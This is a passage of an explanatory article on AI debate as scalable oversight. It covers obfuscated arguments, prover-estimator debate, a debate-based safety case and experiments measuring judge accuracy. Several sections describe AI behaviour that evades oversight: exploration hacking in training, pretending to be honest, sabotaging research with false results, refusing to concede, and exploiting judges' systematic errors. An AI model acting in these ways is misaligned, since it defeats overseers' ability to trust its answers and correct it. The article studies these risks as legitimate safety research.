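| 1 | 1.001 | 50.03% |
| 100 | 1.11 | 53% |
| 500 | 2 | 67% |
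| 900 | 10 | 91% |

The opponent therefore defeats obfuscated arguments hardly more often than sound ones, and an argument that survives the debate has gained almost no support.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct arguments too complex to check. To defend a false claim, a debater picks a second claim that seems about as likely to be true as false. The debater asserts the second claim, and also that if it is true, so is the first. Together these two statements imply the false claim, and exactly one of them is wrong. The error is the second claim if that claim is false, and the "if" statement otherwise. An opponent who doesn't know whether the second claim is true can't tell which statement to attack. The debater can split both statements again in a similar way, and after ten rounds the argument has 1,024 parts, one of which is false.

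A more concrete example is factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is vastly harder. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But they built obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and they saw no equally clear warning sign in those.

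An honest expert may find an argument suspicious without being able to say why. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems can recognise a needlessly messy approach, but can't turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. In the sound arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out for comparison, less than half of the argument already contained around 30 claims. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

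They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single error in it, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it contains many errors. This limits debate to a much smaller class of problems than PSPACE. Formal mathematics avoids the problem because Lean checks every step, but other subjects have no such checker for steps that depend on human judgement.

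### Writing out every step

One reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), accepts the limit on size and tries to save the judge's time within it. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob examines every step, using what he has learned about how people would judge each one, and points to a faulty one. The judge checks only that step, even if the argument has 1,000.

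Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater can win this way using little more computing than solving the problem takes, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For a long legal contract, a person might have to judge only a few sentences. They extend the result to human judges whose answers vary by chance, and wrote that proof in Lean.

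The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the debaters. But a complete argument must exist in steps a person could check, and a debater must be able to write it all down. For example, a programmer would have to document how and why every part of a program works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. An AI system might recognise a good design at once, as an expert does, but need billions of steps to explain it fully in human terms. The 2018 proposal was powerful because its debaters expanded only the disputed branch of an argument. The doubly efficient method rules out obfuscation by giving up that shortcut.

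Someone still has to look at the disputed step, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge needs to read. They call this quantity debate query complexity, and they measure it in bits, or single yes-or-no symbols. Suppose Alice records the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and each operation combines two earlier results. Bob names an operation that she got wrong. The judge reads its position, her result and the two earlier results that it depends on:

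bits read = log₂(number of operations) + 3

For 1,024 operations this is 10 + 3 = 13 bits, and for a billion it is about 33. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for every problem in PSPACE. They estimate about 20 bits for a question a million bits long. If the answer depends on every part of the question, the judge can't do much better than this, even by choosing at random what to read.

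These figures do not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the proof again gives the debaters unlimited computing power. It assumes that Bob has already found the faulty operation, and the figures cover only what the judge must read after that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the figures would stay this low if the debaters had realistic computing power, or if the judge had to make human value judgements instead of checking an operation.

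### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reply by changing what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true and doesn't have to say which part is wrong. Alice then picks a part and says whether his figure is too high or too low. She scores more the further off he is, and loses if she has picked the wrong direction.

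Suppose Alice hides one error among 1,000 steps, arranged as ten parts with ten sections of ten steps each. Neither side knows where the error is. Bob gives each of the ten parts a 90% chance of being true. When Alice picks one, he gives each of its sections 99%, and when she picks a section, he gives each step 99.9%. A human then judges the step she picks. If she bets that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so her average gain is

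0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

In this game, Alice could gain an advantage only if she knew more than Bob about where the error is, so an argument that neither of them understands doesn't help her. In the 2018 game, it didn't matter whether she knew where the error was, because Bob had to find it.

The same method can also be used against honest arguments. Suppose all 1,000 steps are correct, but Bob claims that exactly one is wrong and again gives each step a 99.9% chance of being correct. Alice knows every figure should be 100%, but she earns almost nothing for correcting an error of 0.1 percentage points, even though Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion.

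The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small errors in the parts cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part changes between true and false with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. The smaller ρ is, the more robust the argument. The table compares three arguments.

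| Argument | Least that must be wrong to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 steps must be right | 1 of the 1,000 steps | 1,000 |
| Most studies support a drug, by 50 to 49 | 1 of the 50 supporting studies | 50 |
| Most studies support a drug, by two to one | A quarter of the supporting studies | 4 |

If two-thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those would have to count against it instead to remove the majority. Bob therefore can't cast serious doubt on the conclusion without casting serious doubt on many individual studies, and Alice can benefit by defending them.

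Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument is stable and it knows whether each part is true. They also prove that an honest estimator, using a comparable amount of computing, can limit a dishonest prover's average reward even when the prover's argument is unstable. Instability therefore doesn't make the method accept false arguments, but it does make the method less useful, because true arguments that are too unstable are rejected.

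The amounts of computing may not be comparable when Alice can split a claim into many parts, because the bound in the proof grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each round. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so real debates would need splits into fewer parts than in the example above. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. Bob's best strategy also depends on Alice's, which could make training harder.

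The main theorem in the paper's first version had an error caused by the way the paper defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the team found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### When random checks are enough

Some of the same researchers have since proposed a simpler game in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob can show that ρ is above an agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend her answer about that part in the next round. A human judges the last round.

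If Alice is lying about a two-to-one majority of studies, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as supporting the drug must not really support it. Checking one of them at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim. In general, the chance is at least 1 in ρ per round, so over d rounds it is at least 1 in ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, and 300 repetitions would catch a liar about 99% of the time. If each round had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

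This game removes two weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does. But it covers only the same stable arguments. This limit is hard to avoid, because Li and colleagues prove that any method that can only ask people for judgements, without knowing how they reach them, needs a number of judgements that grows in proportion to ρ^d. For the chain of 1,000 steps, no such method can do much better than checking most of the steps.

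Bob does not need to know anything about the subject in this game. He studies how Alice's argument fits together and draws a part at random, so the judge may not need a second debater. Chen and colleagues show that one AI system can be enough. In their method, the system proves to the judge that it carried out a computation correctly, and the judge checks a small sample of the human judgements that the computation relied on. This works if the result would stay the same even if a small share of those judgements were wrong. They consider this a natural requirement, because people make mistakes anyway, and they suggest meeting it by asking several people or rephrasing the question. However, their method requires the computation to be fixed in advance, while debaters can work out the argument as they go.

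When arguments are stable, much of the truth advantage comes from the arguments themselves. A stable argument for a false claim must contain many false parts, so even a random check has a fair chance of finding one. An opponent's knowledge matters more for fragile arguments, where these guarantees fail.

We don't know how many important questions have stable arguments. The argument for a scientific conclusion is often stable if it rests on dozens of independent studies. Arguments about what a contract means may be fragile, since a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. An argument that a program is secure may be fragile too, because one security hole makes the program insecure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the prover-estimator paper that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and save debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.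 This would work well if nearly all fragile arguments were mathematical, but the contract example suggests that many aren't.

### What a safety case would also need

Even a debate game that always favoured the truth would not be enough to show that an AI system trained on it was safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. They don't think anyone can yet make the argument convincingly.

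The developer would first have to show that training had taught the system to play the game about as well as possible. A system might deliberately avoid certain strong arguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them when they win, which is called exploration hacking. If Bob never tries the argument that would expose Alice, lying may look like the best strategy when it isn't. One proposed test is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her rewards don't fall much, this is evidence that Alice had not been holding back strong strategies. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that training might also go in circles, with debaters becoming honest, forgetting how to expose lies and then finding that lying wins again.

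Next, the developer would have to show that a system that plays well makes few mistakes. This requires a game that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments, and the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to provide one. It also requires people to judge the final claims reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues therefore leave out questions about values and keep to technical ones, on which they expect people to be less biased.

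A system that seemed honest in training could behave differently once people started using it, either because it met new kinds of tasks or because it had only pretended to be honest. Under the plan, the developer would keep using debates to evaluate the system's answers and actions during use, and would regularly retrain it on the results.

Finally, the system must be used only where a few errors can't cause a disaster. Debate can at best limit how often the system goes wrong, and an agent that errs in 1% of 10,000 decisions still makes 100 errors. In the sketch, one copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and then sends back a research paper. The developer resets the data centre after each run so the agent can't build up a plan over many small steps. The same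 error rate would be unacceptable for an agent that ran a power grid, where a single wrong action could black out a country.

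## Measured accuracy of judges in AI debates

A safety case based on debate needs judges who usually pick the right side. Proofs can't show that real judges will, so researchers test them on questions with known answers. They keep the answer from the judge, let two debaters argue about the question, and count how often the judge chooses correctly.

### The standard experiment

Each question usually has two possible answers, one of them right. The judge may answer alone, hear a single consultant argue for an answer that the researchers picked at random, or hear a debate. Comparing debate with consultancy shows the effect of adding an opponent, and comparing it with the judge alone shows whether debate improves accuracy at all. If judges score 70% alone, 60% after consultancy and 68% after debate, adding an opponent helps, but judges are still more accurate alone.

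In this design, the truth advantage is twice the gain in accuracy over the judge alone. If debate raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, debaters with the right answer win 10 percentage points more often than if the judge had decided alone, and debaters with the wrong answer win 10 points less often, so the truth advantage is 20 points.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of how companies train chatbots, with people rewarding answers that look right to them. The consultant argues for a random answer, so it is wrong half the time, which real chatbots are not. A judge who believes everything scores 50% with this consultant, but would score 90% with one that picks its own answer and is right 90% of the time. Consultancy with random answers is therefore fairly easy to beat. Some experiments instead use open consultancy,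 in which the AI system chooses what to argue for.

### Stories the judge has not read

The first results came from two 2022 studies in which Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue about long stories in front of judges who had not read the full text. Neither one nor two turns of debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

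Michael and colleagues allowed longer exchanges. Their 19 participants, most from New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories. The only parts of a story the judge saw were short quotations, which the software verified as exact. Judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate, but they lost a few points for each extra round.

Judges were right after 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, and judges needed to see 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could supply it. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the team added consultancy months after the debates began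 and the participants changed over time.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and it was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one.

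In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one a judge would probably find most persuasive.

| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

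Choosing more persuasive arguments from among 16 drafts made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Supporters of debate had hoped for this result, but such selection optimizes for persuasiveness much less strongly than training a debater to win. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

### Why checked quotations favour the honest side

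Suppose a story ends with a pilot confessing that she sabotaged her ship, and two debaters disagree about who did it. The one who names the pilot can quote the confession, while the one who names the engineer can quote a suspicious remark but can't invent a confession, because the software would mark it as unverified. If the next sentence of the story makes the remark look innocent, the opponent can quote that sentence.

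The debaters in these experiments meet Milgrom and Roberts's conditions for the truth to come out, as do the landlord and tenant with photographs of the same flat. The experiments therefore mainly confirm that real judges and debaters can use such evidence.

The choice of questions also helped. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every careful reader had agreed, so the text nearly always determined the answer. The stories were fictional, so judges started with little idea of the answer and had much room to improve.

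Khan and colleagues also used an AI judge to test how much the quotations mattered. Accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote, lower when they could also argue, and lowest when they could argue but not quote. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the dishonest debater. Without quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and the judge could not disprove it.

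An AI judge that read the story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% after debate. These experiments are therefore most relevant to questions that depend on more material than anyone can read, such as a company's entire email archive, provided that software can check the quotations.

### Debaters that argue against their own beliefs

The honest side may also win because AI models are better at arguing for what they believe. Developers train them to be honest, and on most test questions they probably believe the right answer.

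Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied debates on questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their opinions several times, rewording the questions, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other from both sides. All four won more often when they argued for their own opinion. But when another AI model compared single arguments without knowing the debaters' opinions, it rated those written against the debater's own opinion as clearer and more relevant.

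Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments. A simpler explanation is that the debate judge, also an AI model, shared many of the debaters' opinions. When different debaters argued the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time. If the models have similar moral views, a debater arguing for its own opinion was often arguing for the judge's too, and could win with the weaker argument.

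Either explanation limits what experiments with known answers can show. If the debaters and the judge all believe the right answer beforehand, the honest side has an advantage that does not come from the debate. On a question where they share a false belief, the side arguing for that belief would have the same advantage.

The study also found that the judge tended to favour whoever spoke second, because nobody could reply to the last speech. Many experiments avoid this by having both debaters write at the same time.

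### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues compared questions about a text that only the debaters could read with questions on which the judge and the debaters saw the same material. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science questions and exam questions with pictures. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the same model or a weaker one judged.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine question sets. On the three sets with a text hidden from the judge, they were also more accurate with debate than alone, but no more accurate than a judge who could read the text. On the other six, debate had little or no advantage over the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest this may be partly because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge debates.

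The debaters may also have had less new information to give the judge. They can quote from a text the judge hasn't seen, but when everyone sees the same physics problem, they can only point to a step in the reasoning. A judge who can't check that step is no better off than the Trento listeners who heard conflicting reports.

Debate still had an advantage when the AI system chose which answer to defend. Judges were as likely to believe a lone consultant when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected wrong answers much more often and right answers only slightly more often. If developers trained a model on these verdicts, debate would therefore reinforce fewer of the model's existing mistakes.

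### A critic who is better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps even though nothing is hidden from the judge. One AI model solves a problem and defends its solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The critic is free to take either side, so neither has to argue against its own assessment. The comparison condition, open consultancy, has no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles.

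Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising incorrect ones. A judge therefore can't score well by approving everything. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41 out of 100.

The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

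| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

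The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked less when a critic was present, and tended to summarise its opinion as if it were testimony.

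This critic-judge gap predicted the results better than the gap between a model's skill at checking solutions and its skill at producing them. All five debaters were better at checking, including the two whose criticism didn't help.

Where debate helped, it did so mainly because judges approved fewer incorrect solutions. The share of incorrect solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

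Rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pair. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Khan and colleagues had already found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Unlike the later rounds of the theoretical game, ordinary rebuttals don't have to narrow the dispute.

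The successful judges' scores were within 3 points of their critics' scores, so a supervisor who adopted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The benefit seems to come more from a good second opinion than from an argument between opponents. With only five pairs, the study doesn't show whether the critic's skill or the judge's checking mattered more, because both failed in the same two pairs. The successful pairs were also the most capable.

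### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, who have no reason to prefer one answer, people judging a public controversy may have held an opinion for years. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether cloth masks block less virus than surgical ones, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o. The AI systems had relevant scientific sources to cite.

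| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved the accuracy of mainstream and sceptical judges equally, by about 7 points. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, though that contrast could be due to chance. As a result, debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points), a difference that Rahman and colleagues emphasise.

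In their published figures, lone consultants arguing for the right answer raised judges' accuracy from about 62% to 84%, and those arguing for the wrong answer lowered it from about 61% to 37%. The two effects nearly cancel out, giving a truth advantage of about −1.5 points, compared with about 14 points for debate. The result for consultants is much like that for the AI persuaders who argued both for and against conspiracy theories.

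Mainstream judges also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debates (9%) than in consultancies (23%).

Rahman and colleagues repeated the COVID-19 test with AI judges and added claims about climate change, which no human judged. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of the COVID-19 debates. This rose to 78.5% when it played one of the human judges, with that person's background and beliefs, and the debaters knew which person it was playing.

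In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few of them knew much about, such as supersonic passenger flight and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant then judged a single, more specific claim, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for these aircraft or only supported early research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in short speeches.

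Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after) but made people more confident.

These figures probably make debate look somewhat better than it is. The debate group started 10 points behind the consultancy group and finished 9 points ahead. With about 100 people in each condition, the debate group's low starting score may have been partly bad luck, which would tend to even out when people answered again. No group answered twice without hearing arguments, so the size of this effect is unknown.

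Another group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after, but the rise was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that debate corrected the underlying belief.

Judges' confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Among people who judged the claim they had read about, 61% were right overall, as were 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, excluding human verdicts below 75% confidence left about two-thirds of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of them. A supervisor could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further review.

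### AI models as judges

Developers would need far more judgements than people could provide, so AI models would have to make most of them. Carro and colleagues gave several AI models the same debates to judge.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
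| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so debate could correct few errors and could still introduce new ones. Gemma, a small model, did no better than guessing after the debates, probably because it could not evaluate the arguments. Two other small models also became less accurate, but not significantly.

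The researchers then instructed some judges to hold a true or false general belief, to make them more like the human participants. Debate now significantly improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50% to 60%, and GPT-4o, from 54% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate if its assigned belief was true and less accurate if it was false. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that stuck to a false belief may simply have been following the first instruction.

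### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues regrouped their human participants' answers into panels, where the majority can outvote a judge who makes a mistake. Majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence, so that one person who is 90% confident outweighs two who are each 40% confident, raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

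Majority voting can exaggerate how much debate improves accuracy. If three judges each have a 45% chance of being right and decide independently, their majority is right 43% of the time. If debate raises each judge's chance to 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time. The majority's accuracy rises by 22 percentage points, although each judge's rises by only 15.

Human panels did not judge debates more accurately after discussing them together. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When each person instead discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

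For AI judges, the makeup of the panel mattered more than its size. Carro and colleagues assigned true general beliefs to some judges and false ones to others, giving one side a majority of one. Some panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed five different models. The table shows how often judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion.

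| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges in the minority yielded to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even though those who were right were more confident. This difference was not statistically significant after allowing for confidence. The effect of mixing models was significant only in panels of seven, where discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy more, from 49.0% to 44.0%.

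Unlike people solving Wason's card puzzle, these judges could not demonstrate the right answer, because they were discussing facts they could not look up. Copies of a model also have the same knowledge, so a copy with the right answer can give the others little new information, though a different model might give them more.

However, mixed panels had other advantages, since their members had different invented backgrounds and were more accurate before the debate began. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, which might work better than discussion.

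Copies of the same judge can still help cancel out random mistakes, but they can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. When Khan and colleagues had the same AI judge evaluate each debate three times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by 4 points. Majority voting didn't help after consultancies.

### Cooperation instead of debate

Debaters in most of these experiments must defend their answer to the end, even if the opponent convinces them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), either debater can adopt the other's answer after each turn. The debaters are two AI models that disagree, and they look for the crux, the premise or step on which their dispute depends. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a much weaker model then gives the final answer.

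The researchers used 620 difficult exam questions on which two models had disagreed and one was right. On average, the weak judges were right 19.6% of the time alone, 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% after a cooperative discussion. Debate thus did no better than a coin toss between the two answers. Judges were right 57.0% of the time when each model made its case without seeing the other's, so the exchange of arguments in debate lowered accuracy on average.

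The weakest judges scored about 6 points higher with cooperation than with debate, while stronger judges scored about 3 points higher with debate. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison with only one of their two pairs of models.

The judges contributed very little to the cooperative method. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on each set of questions, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. In over a third of cases, they agreed on the wrong answer. The better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so a judge who trusted it would have done slightly better than one who waited for the discussion.

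Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to find the truth. A deceptive model could refuse to concede and wait for its honest partner to give way, so cooperation offers little protection against deception, though it may suit a supervisor who worries about honest mistakes. Debate, by contrast, is meant to work even when one side is lying.

### Results by condition

In the table, percentages are judges' accuracy and points are differences in macro-F1. The AI judges were weaker than the debaters unless marked otherwise.

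| Study | Hidden from the judge | Judge | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Full text | People | Stories | No significant gain |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Text, except checked quotations | People | Stories | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Text, except checked quotations | People | Stories | Debate 78%, consultancy 80% |
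| Khan and colleagues | Text, except checked quotations | People | Stories | Alone 60%, consultancy 78%, debate 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Text, except checked quotations | AI, similar ability | Stories | Alone 48%, consultancy 54%, debate 76% |
| Kenton and colleagues | Text, except checked quotations | AI, weaker or equal | Reading and science | Debate better than judge alone, but not than judge with text |
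| Kenton and colleagues | Nothing | AI, weaker or equal | Mathematics, logic, science, pictures | Debate better than consultancy, little or no gain over judge alone |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sources, unless cited | People with firm opinions | COVID-19 claims | Debate 63% to 70%, consultancy 61% to 60% |
| Elasky and colleagues, three pairs | Nothing | AI, worse than the critic | Code and puzzles | Debate 7 to 16 points better than consultancy |
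| Elasky and colleagues, two pairs | Nothing | AI, about as good as the critic | Code | No significant difference |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Nothing | People without expertise | Science and technology | Debate 41% to 58%, consultancy 51% to 49% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Nothing | AI, from small to advanced | Science and technology | From a 6-point gain to a 25-point loss in accuracy |
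| Jiang and colleagues | Nothing | AI, much weaker | Difficult exam questions | Debate 49%, separate arguments 57%, cooperation 62% |

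## Debaters that exploit the judge's weaknesses

In nearly all of these experiments, the debaters were ordinary AI models told to argue. Under the 2018 proposal, developers would train the debaters to win, so if the judge tends to side with the longer speech, the debaters will learn to write longer speeches. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

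Random errors by the judge do less harm than repeatable ones, because a debater can't aim for them. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of small claims, and a dishonest debater could use any of 100 different false claims to support the same falsehood. If the judge's errors on these claims are independent, there is a 63% chance that the judge will accept at least one. If the errors are also repeatable, the debater can learn through training which claims the judge accepts.

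Irving and colleagues described part of this problem in 2018. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) still treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate, and discusses rule changes that would only partly fix it.

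### When rhetoric cancels out

Suppose the honest side wins 75% of plain debates, which is odds of 3 to 1. Now suppose there is a trick, such as confident jargon, that triples the odds of whoever uses it. Then

odds that the honest side wins = 3 × honest side's bonus ÷ dishonest side's bonus

where the bonus is 3 for a side that uses the trick and 1 for a side that doesn't.

| Who uses the trick | Odds for the honest side | Honest side wins |
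|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Only the honest side | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Only the dishonest side | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Both sides | 3 to 1 | 75% |

If only the dishonest side uses the trick, the truth advantage disappears, even though the honest argument is as good as before. If the trick multiplied the dishonest side's odds of winning by nine, the honest side would lose 75% of the time.

The trick helps whichever debater uses it, whatever the other does, so training should push both to use it. That would put them in the last row, where the bonuses cancel and the honest side is back at 75%. The optimistic case for debate is that manipulation does no harm if both sides are equally good at it.

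In practice the bonuses may not be equal. A judge's false belief helps only the side defending it. Whoever speaks last can use tricks that the other side has no chance to answer. Jargon from both sides may also make the evidence harder to find, which would lower the 3 in the formula.

The same arithmetic applies when one model answers questions and a judge accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose the judge at first accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. As the model gets better at sounding right, it multiplies the odds that the judge accepts each answer, whether right or wrong. A critic who attacks every answer divides those odds.

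| Model's bonus | Critic's bonus | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| 9 | 1 | 96% | 75% | 21 |
| 81 | 1 | 99.6% | 96% | 3 |
| 81 | 81 | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| 1 | 81 | 4% | 0.4% | 3 |

The gap is how much the model gains in training by being right. Once it is very persuasive, it gains almost nothing by solving the problem. An equally persuasive critic restores the gap, but a much more persuasive one removes it again, because the judge then rejects nearly everything.

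### Rhetoric in detective debates

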